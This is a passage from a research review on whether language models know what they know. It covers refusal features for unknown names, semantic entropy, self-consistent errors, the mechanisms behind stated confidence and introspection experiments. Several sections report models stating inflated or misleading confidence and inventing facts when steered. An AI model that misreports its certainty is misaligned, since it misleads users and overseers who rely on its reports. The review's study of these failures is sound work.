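and did the same in reverse to find features for unknown names. They chose the features whose worst score across the four categories was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

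These features affect behaviour when they are added to a model's activations, a technique called steering. Adding the unknown-name feature to the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

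The added feature was about twice as large as the activations, so steering alone shows what the feature can do but not how much it normally matters. Ferrando and colleagues therefore changed the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. They had found the features in the version of the model that only predicts text, so post-training seems to have given an existing signal a new use.

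Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, part of the network pushes the model towards declining to answer. Features for familiar names suppress this response, so the model answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines questions about an unfamiliar name.

The mechanism can misfire because a model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model doesn't know the answer. The model must still produce a next token, so it writes what usually follows such a question, like a plausible title or date. The same error could occur with a famous bridge whose opening date the model never learned.

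Familiarity also does not guarantee that the model's answer is correct. In the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering the familiarity features still worked on this wrong fact.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach needs no training and no access to activations. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations.

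Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, since "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore measures variation in meaning. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them in the same group if so. The probability of a group *c* is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

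P(*c* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*) over all answers *s* in *c*

SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) ln P(*c* | *x*) over all groups *c*

If the token probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace P(*c* | *x*). Suppose a model answers the bridge question ten times, each time in different words:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (*p*) | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
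| It opened in 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| It opened in 1930 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Counting the ten wordings as ten different answers would also give 2.30, which would hide that six of them agree. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. With six answers for 1932 and four for 1934, it is 0.67. With six for 1932 and four for four other years, it is 1.23, although the most common answer has the same 60% share.

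The entropy depends on how strictly the system groups the answers. "May 1932" implies "1932", but "1932" does not imply "May 1932". If two of the six answers include the month, strict grouping separates them from the other four and raises the entropy to 1.28, although the model is no less sure of the year. Farquhar and colleagues found such a case with the launch date of a television service. Questions with several correct answers also raise the entropy, even when the model knows those answers, as in the English Civil War example from Goloburda and colleagues.

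Farquhar and colleagues compared methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a probe. Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because it needs ten extra answers to each question and another model to compare them.

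Long texts take more steps to check. Farquhar and colleagues split short biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. Regenerating a sentence and comparing the versions would not work, because the model might mention a person's family the first time and their profession the next, even if it was sure of both.

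### Errors that one try can hide

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, shows how much a single answer can conceal. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

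The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. All five reached 100% when one success was enough, so they could solve the tasks but did not do so every time. Among all 18 models, the largest gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was 80.1 percentage points.

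Part of the fall is arithmetic, since if each try succeeds 97% of the time, four independent tries will all succeed only 89% of the time. The scores probably also exaggerate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

Repeated sampling can catch these errors because the model gives the wrong answer on only some tries. Asking variants of the question can also catch a model that always answers one version correctly but fails a similar one. Semantic entropy in its usual form would miss this because it repeats the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question as an extension.

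Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text. A model's forecast of its own accuracy may be of little use in predicting such errors. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models forecast about 84% accuracy on a type of visual question whether or not they could answer the examples they saw.

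### Errors that appear on every try

Agreement among sampled answers shows that a model's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be false. If many documents in the training data give the wrong opening date for a bridge, the model may repeat that date ten times out of ten. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows well.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question again. For each wrong answer, they generated 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether repeated answers agree would therefore catch a smaller share of the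 errors in larger models.

They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from the two kinds of error, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
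| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy performed poorly largely because Tan and colleagues had selected the repeated errors for agreement among the model's answers. The probe results are more informative because they show that activations hold some evidence of error even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, though less than when its wrong answers vary.

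The method in the last row has a second model read the first model's answer, then combines a probe on the second model's activations with the original probe. This helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But not all of the improvement comes from self-knowledge. When Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check a 7-billion-parameter model, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

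A second model helps less when both models fail the same questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of 100 commonsense questions, eight Claude and GPT models all failed the same three questions in every run. The best of eight models in *HumanSightBench* (2026) solved only 65.6% of its visual questions within three tries, although the test includes only questions that people can solve. These results make it risky to treat a second model as an independent check, although they don't show that the models gave the same wrong answers.

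### Newer models and unfamiliar subjects

Tan and colleagues' probes did better on unfamiliar questions than those of Farquhar and colleagues. This could be because Tan and colleagues used a small neural network and chose the layer that worked best, while Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler classifier on the final layer. Moving between trivia and science is also a small change, since both use short factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on a larger change, from trivia to completing stories, and it did little better than chance. A probe may therefore work on questions similar to its training set, but a developer should test it again before using it on a different kind of task.

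The evidence for current models is thinner. The four models in Tan and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading systems. Semantic entropy at least needs no training examples, so it cannot overfit to a particular subject. Humanity's First Exam also shows that the best models of late 2026 still make errors that vary between tries. P(True) improved with model size in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, so it may work better on stronger models. But Goloburda and colleagues' results on mixed kinds of uncertainty suggest that no signal is yet reliable enough to use alone.

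It is harder to tell whether a model knows something when it reasons at length before answering. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models made false claims with high confidence, and reflecting on their own reasoning reinforced the errors. Agreement between the steps of one line of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct, since a later step may build on an earlier mistake.

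*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose between signals by ranking them by how much information each retains. Activations contain everything that determines the next-token probabilities, and grouping answers by meaning discards further detail. Sometimes that detail is noise. When a model expresses the same opinion in many phrasings, its token probabilities are spread out, but grouping by meaning correctly shows that its view is stable. In other cases the lost detail matters. On a mathematics question, a very small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, but its activations were close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

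## How a model produces a stated confidence

Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932, and when the user asks how sure it is, it replies "90%". The model might assess its answer when the user asks, or it might already have done so while answering. The number could reflect the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in "1932", some other evaluation of the answer, or a tendency to write high numbers. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the model's activations at chosen points and checking whether its stated confidence changes.

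### Two hypotheses about timing

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model works out a confidence rating from the question and answer only when someone requests one. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model forms an estimate automatically as it finishes the answer, stores it in its activations and retrieves it on request.

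They also asked what the rating measures, a question psychologists have long debated about human confidence. In first-order theories, confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the choice, which for a language model would be the token probabilities. In second-order theories, a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards. Only a second-order system can commit to an answer and then recognise that it is probably wrong.

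The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights and 62 layers. The model first answered each question. It then received a new prompt containing the question, its answer, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The model answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

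The important tokens in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the colon at the very end, where the model produces its rating. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the line break's activations cannot depend on the rating instructions that follow it. If those activations hold an estimate that the model later uses, the model must have formed it before reading the request for a rating. A weakness of this design is that the prompt begins by telling the model it will see an answer it gave earlier, which could lead it to assess that answer without being asked.

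### Changing the activations

Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model's activations. To find a steering direction, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the model had computed the answer's first token.

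Patching tests whether the activations at one place contain enough information to restore a behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the tokens of confident answers with an uninformative average, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of it, but both hypotheses predict this, because the model computes the rating directly from that token. In the reverse test, replacing only the line break's activations with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

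Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores an estimate of confidence or only the answer by copying its activations from one question to another. Activations from an answer with a low confidence rating lowered the rating of an answer with a high one, and the opposite swap raised the rating. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, which controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations would cause.

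The last technique traces how information moves through the model. Tokens receive information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block attention between two chosen positions. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt, in which they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
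|---|---|---|
| From question and answer to final colon | About 10%, the same as a control route | None |
| From line break to final colon | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From answer to line break | About 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break first and then to the colon. This supports cached retrieval, though it is probably not the only route. With the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because information can also travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them. Cutting all later tokens off from the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break kept its access to the answer. Some of the assessment may therefore happen in the instruction tokens, after the request.

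### What the stored estimate contains

Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities explain little of the variation in a model's stated confidence. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of it, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that the model makes a richer, second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, rather than simply reading off token probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) links the same stored state to a model's ability to detect its own mistakes.

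Despite the extra information, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75.

The first author's later paper suggests what else the ratings contain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating prompt did not mention this later choice. Kumaran then calculated

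decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting the choice − AUROC for predicting correctness.

The gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The gap for token probabilities in the models that did not reason before answering averaged 0.015, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that withholds every answer rated below some cutoff will make choices that match its ratings perfectly, however poor the ratings are. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. For ratings in words, the remainder still predicted the model's choices (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This shows that the ratings contain something that influences the choice and is unrelated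 to the truth. It could be either a separate signal of readiness to commit or an error in the model's estimate that affects both the rating and the choice.

The activations of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, show a similar split. Right after the answer, one probe predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along a direction tied to stated confidence, after removing its overlap with token probabilities, also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

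### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for information about accuracy and stated confidence inside models with 7 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when told to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

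A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and cosine similarity compares two such directions:

cos(*a*, *c*) = (*a* · *c*) / (|*a*| |*c*|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 between the accuracy and confidence probes in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

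The small cosine is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because two probes at right angles can still give correlated readings. If *h* is the list of activations, the covariance between the readings *a* · *h* and *c* · *h* is *a*ᵀΣ*c*, where Σ describes how the activations vary together. Right angles guarantee a covariance of zero only if the activations vary equally and independently in all directions, which is rarely true of a real model. The cosine also depends on how researchers calculate the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine reached 0.26.

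It fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that problem-solving interferes with self-assessment. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect may therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from the reasoning.

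Miao and Ungar's steering results show more directly that the confidence direction affects stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence was 45.3% without steering, 18.2% with the strongest downward steering and 85.8% with the strongest upward steering. They also adjusted the steering for each question until the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe, which reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. This result is more useful for understanding how the model produces a stated confidence than for correcting it in practice, because anyone with access to the activations could show users the probe's estimate instead.

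### Circuits that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make a model confident in wrong answers. They studied the 3-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. For each wrong answer, they asked the model for a confidence rating in two prompts, one containing its own answer and the other containing the correct answer instead. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers, such as 85 and 90, over low ones, such as 10 and 15. To find the components, they used only cases in which substituting the correct answer sharply reduced this preference.

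Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and many were the same across different sets of questions.

These circuits seem to support whatever answer the model originally gave, and do not detect whether it is wrong. In one example, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced such answers with the correct one ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Over all the cases tested, the preference for high numbers fell by similar amounts (8.50, 7.71 and 8.68 points respectively). But this conclusion applies only to the cases they selected. In others, inserting the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different.

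Steering against the circuit reduced Qwen's ECE on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama on the same set, the best intervention reduced ECE to 0.018, but a standard statistical correction of the stated numbers reduced it to 0.008 without changing the model.

### Whether the findings fit together

The three sets of experiments are compatible, partly because they examine different stages. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model answered, so their measure is closer to P(IK), the model's forecast from the question alone. Kumaran and colleagues studied the activations right after an answer, and Zhao and colleagues studied how the model turns its assessment of an existing answer into a number. A plausible account is that the model stores an assessment as it finishes answering, and later components use it to produce a rating, often with an upward bias. Nobody has yet tested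 this full sequence in one model.

Their interpretations are harder to reconcile. Kumaran and colleagues see stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar see it as a failure to report what the model knows. Kumaran's later results suggest a middle position, in which the model does store an assessment that affects its behaviour, but this assessment is only partly about correctness.

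Models also seem to differ in how much accurate self-knowledge they leave unreported. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that stated confidence in Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of only 0.554, while the best of six probes on its activations reached 0.837. In Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, the correctness probe was no better than a combination of token probabilities and the model's own ratings. The larger model therefore had little hidden information about correctness that a better report could reveal, at least right after the answer.

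### How far results from small models reach

Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of Cacioli's trivia questions but answered only 57.2% of them correctly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a similar pattern in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

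Larger models can behave the same way. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to state its confidence as a number, it gave 100 on more than 98% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The four non-reasoning models in that test each answered fewer than half of those questions correctly. Gemma's ratings varied more when it chose from ten verbal labels, so the numerical format was at least part of the problem.

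Kumaran and colleagues found similar evidence for cached retrieval in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-weight model that reasons in text before answering. But disrupting the line break in Magistral had no effect on its ratings, probably because the model had also stored information about confidence throughout its reasoning. This difference matters because many current models reason at length, and the main Gemma experiments deliberately prevented such reasoning.

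The other findings about internal mechanisms have less support. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search only on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether their result holds in models above 8 billion parameters.

Kumaran's behavioural test needs no access to activations, so it covers larger systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Four reasoning models were tested on four sets of questions, and in 15 of the 16 combinations, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model chose to answer than of whether its answer was correct. The link between stated confidence and commitment is therefore the best supported of these findings for large models, although the test can't show that they use the same internal mechanism as Gemma.

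### Sensitivity to wording

If a rating measured one stable internal quantity, different ways of asking for it should rank answers similarly. Ghosh and colleagues asked in three ways: for a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. They required in advance a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions.

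Under the scoring rule, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. A model that really put its chances at 90% should therefore answer, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90%. The correlations are low partly because nearly all the ratings are 90 or higher and so vary little.

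Larger models appear more consistent. Gemma 3 27B rated the same answers twice, once with the rating instructions before the question and once with them after the answer, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked in different words for the probability that it was correct, or asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted that from 1.

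The average rating moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the model and wording. If a system accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the change in wording alone would reverse its decision on 4 to 9% of answers. Both models' original ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937), but each model made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are imprecise. Developers should still choose a cutoff using the exact prompt that the system will use.

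### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

Most people who use chatbots never ask for a percentage. They judge a model's confidence from its phrasing, such as "It opened in 1932" or "I think it was 1932, but I'm not sure". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing this phrasing with the model's own uncertainty instead of with the facts. For a response with *n* claims, their measure is

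faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σᵢ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based only on how the model expressed it. Confidence here means the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. If six of ten answers give 1932 and the others give different years, confidence in 1932 is 0.6. A flat statement of the date has a decisiveness of about 1 and therefore a faithfulness of 0.6. A hedge that readers take to mean 60% would match the confidence and score 1 for faithfulness.

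Faithfulness differs from calibration because its formula does not use the true date. If a model answers 1932 every time and the bridge opened in 1934, stating 1932 without a hedge is perfectly faithful but wrong. A model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but it is unfaithful whenever its answers vary more on some questions than on others.

Yona and colleagues found that models were poor at expressing their uncertainty in this sense. A model that is usually sure of its answers could get a high average by never hedging, so researchers also calculate an average that gives every level of confidence equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this measure, because its faithfulness on each claim equals its confidence in that claim. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current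 models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so the lowest-scoring of them do no better than a model that states everything as fact.

*MetaFaith* (2025) found that standard prompts improved faithfulness only marginally, while prompts based on human metacognition improved it by up to 61%. Some methods that calibrate confidence against factual accuracy made faithfulness worse. The two aims conflict when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because hedging would better reflect its chance of being right but would misrepresent how consistently it gives that answer.

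## Whether models can observe their own internal states

If a user asks a model how it arrived at 1932, it will probably reply fluently that it recalled the date from articles about the bridge and felt fairly sure of it. That answer reveals little about what happened inside the model. Models learn from text in which people describe remembering, doubting and changing their minds, so they can imitate such descriptions whether or not anything in their activations matches them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore regards models as especially poor sources of trustworthy self-reports.

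A self-description can also be true without coming from self-observation. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say. People's accounts of themselves may not come from self-observation either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research since the 1970s in which people often invented explanations for their own behaviour.

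### What would count as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report through the model's activations and not through text the model has already written, because any reader could infer from three paragraphs about the sea that something had drawn the model to that subject. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate activations that make the word "love" more likely, and the model completes the phrase "I am thinking about" with "love". The report is accurate and the state caused it, but the model may not have represented the fact that it was in that state before it wrote the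 word.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests for introspection without access to a model's activations. It defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. The stronger model serves as an outside observer.

A model's report of its confidence can pass the causal test, because it depends on an internal state, and still fail the observer test, because an outsider could predict the model's errors just as well. Kumaran and colleagues showed this dependence by changing a model's activations after an answer, which changed its stated confidence. But an observer might match the accuracy of the model's ratings by knowing only that the dates of minor bridges are hard to remember.

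### Models predicting their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. In one question, they gave a model the opening "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the completion it would write. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without any written reasoning, and the researchers then checked its answer by having it complete the opening.

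Without extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new tasks. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

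Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about what the model would do. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

They suggest that the model simulates itself by computing the answer it would give and then extracting the property in question. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review before its first token. Self-prediction also gave no advantage in predicting whether the model would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?", which matters more to users. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy,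 while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Judgements about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in models without special training. They used pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. A model's underlying preference between the sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

ΔDirect = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂),

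where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English and calculated ΔMeta, the corresponding difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible answers. If model A has special access to its own knowledge, its answers should track its own preferences more closely than those of another model B:

corr(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_A) > corr(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B)

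This should hold even when B is almost identical to A. Similar models agree about many sentences, so beating a very different model proves little. The 21 open models in the study had 1.5 to 405 billion weights, and some differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The models judged grammar well above chance by both methods. But the correlation between the two methods never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched those of closely related models. The result was the same when models chose the better next word, including in strings of random words, which have no right continuation.

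Song and colleagues think that Binder and colleagues may have mistaken a difference between models for introspection, because Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways. The experiment with changed behaviour does not settle this, since a very similar model might have predicted the changed behaviour equally well. But Song and colleagues' own questions were about English, so a model could answer them from what it has read about grammar without using its own sentence probabilities. Their null result is therefore better evidence that models do not use these probabilities by default than that they cannot. Neither study trained two nearly identical models to predict the behaviour of one of them, which would help separate the explanations. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

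The most relevant test of self-assessment is whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model does. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues ran this test on models about as capable as GPT-3, with mixed but generally positive results.

### Using confidence without reporting it

Animals cannot describe their confidence, so researchers give them a choice, such as skipping a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman adapted this approach for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the team tries to get as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes an invented earlier round that shows how well the teammate does. A model that can use its own confidence should answer the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to the teammate.

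Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so the analysis could compare the model's decisions with its earlier results. Because a model might also pass on a question that just looks hard, Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which remove the influence of other variables, such as a question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

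Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Few models showed an effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better. Correctness is a strict measure, because a model could use its confidence well even if that confidence were often wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy over the answer options in the earlier test, and the highest correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

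These signals rarely improved the results. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. Misleading cues often affected decisions about whether to delegate. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at answering them. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record.

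Another possible explanation is that when "delegate" is listed among several answer letters, a model chooses it only because no answer letter has a high probability. But models could also succeed when their only options were to answer or delegate. Ackerman acknowledges that a model may instead have learned in training which kinds of question it is good at.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt gives a question from the earlier test, tells the model that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asks for a different one. It does not show the previous answer. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, which told the model that its response had been lost. The score is

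lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game has a lift of 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

Ackerman checked whether models were guessing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. When these models changed an answer, they tended to choose the option that had ranked second in the earlier test.

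The models changed their answers more often when they were unsure, which does not fit the idea that a model foresees its answer. A model that did so should fail to change only when it is unsure what it would have said. A simpler mechanism could produce this pattern. If the instruction merely weakens whichever option is leading, a close runner-up will overtake it more easily than a distant one, and the model need not represent the answer as its own.

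### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the causal link directly by placing a known concept in a model's activations and asking whether it could detect it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
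2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials but not on others.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and named the right concept. The order matters because steering a model toward a concept such as bread can make it talk about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text.

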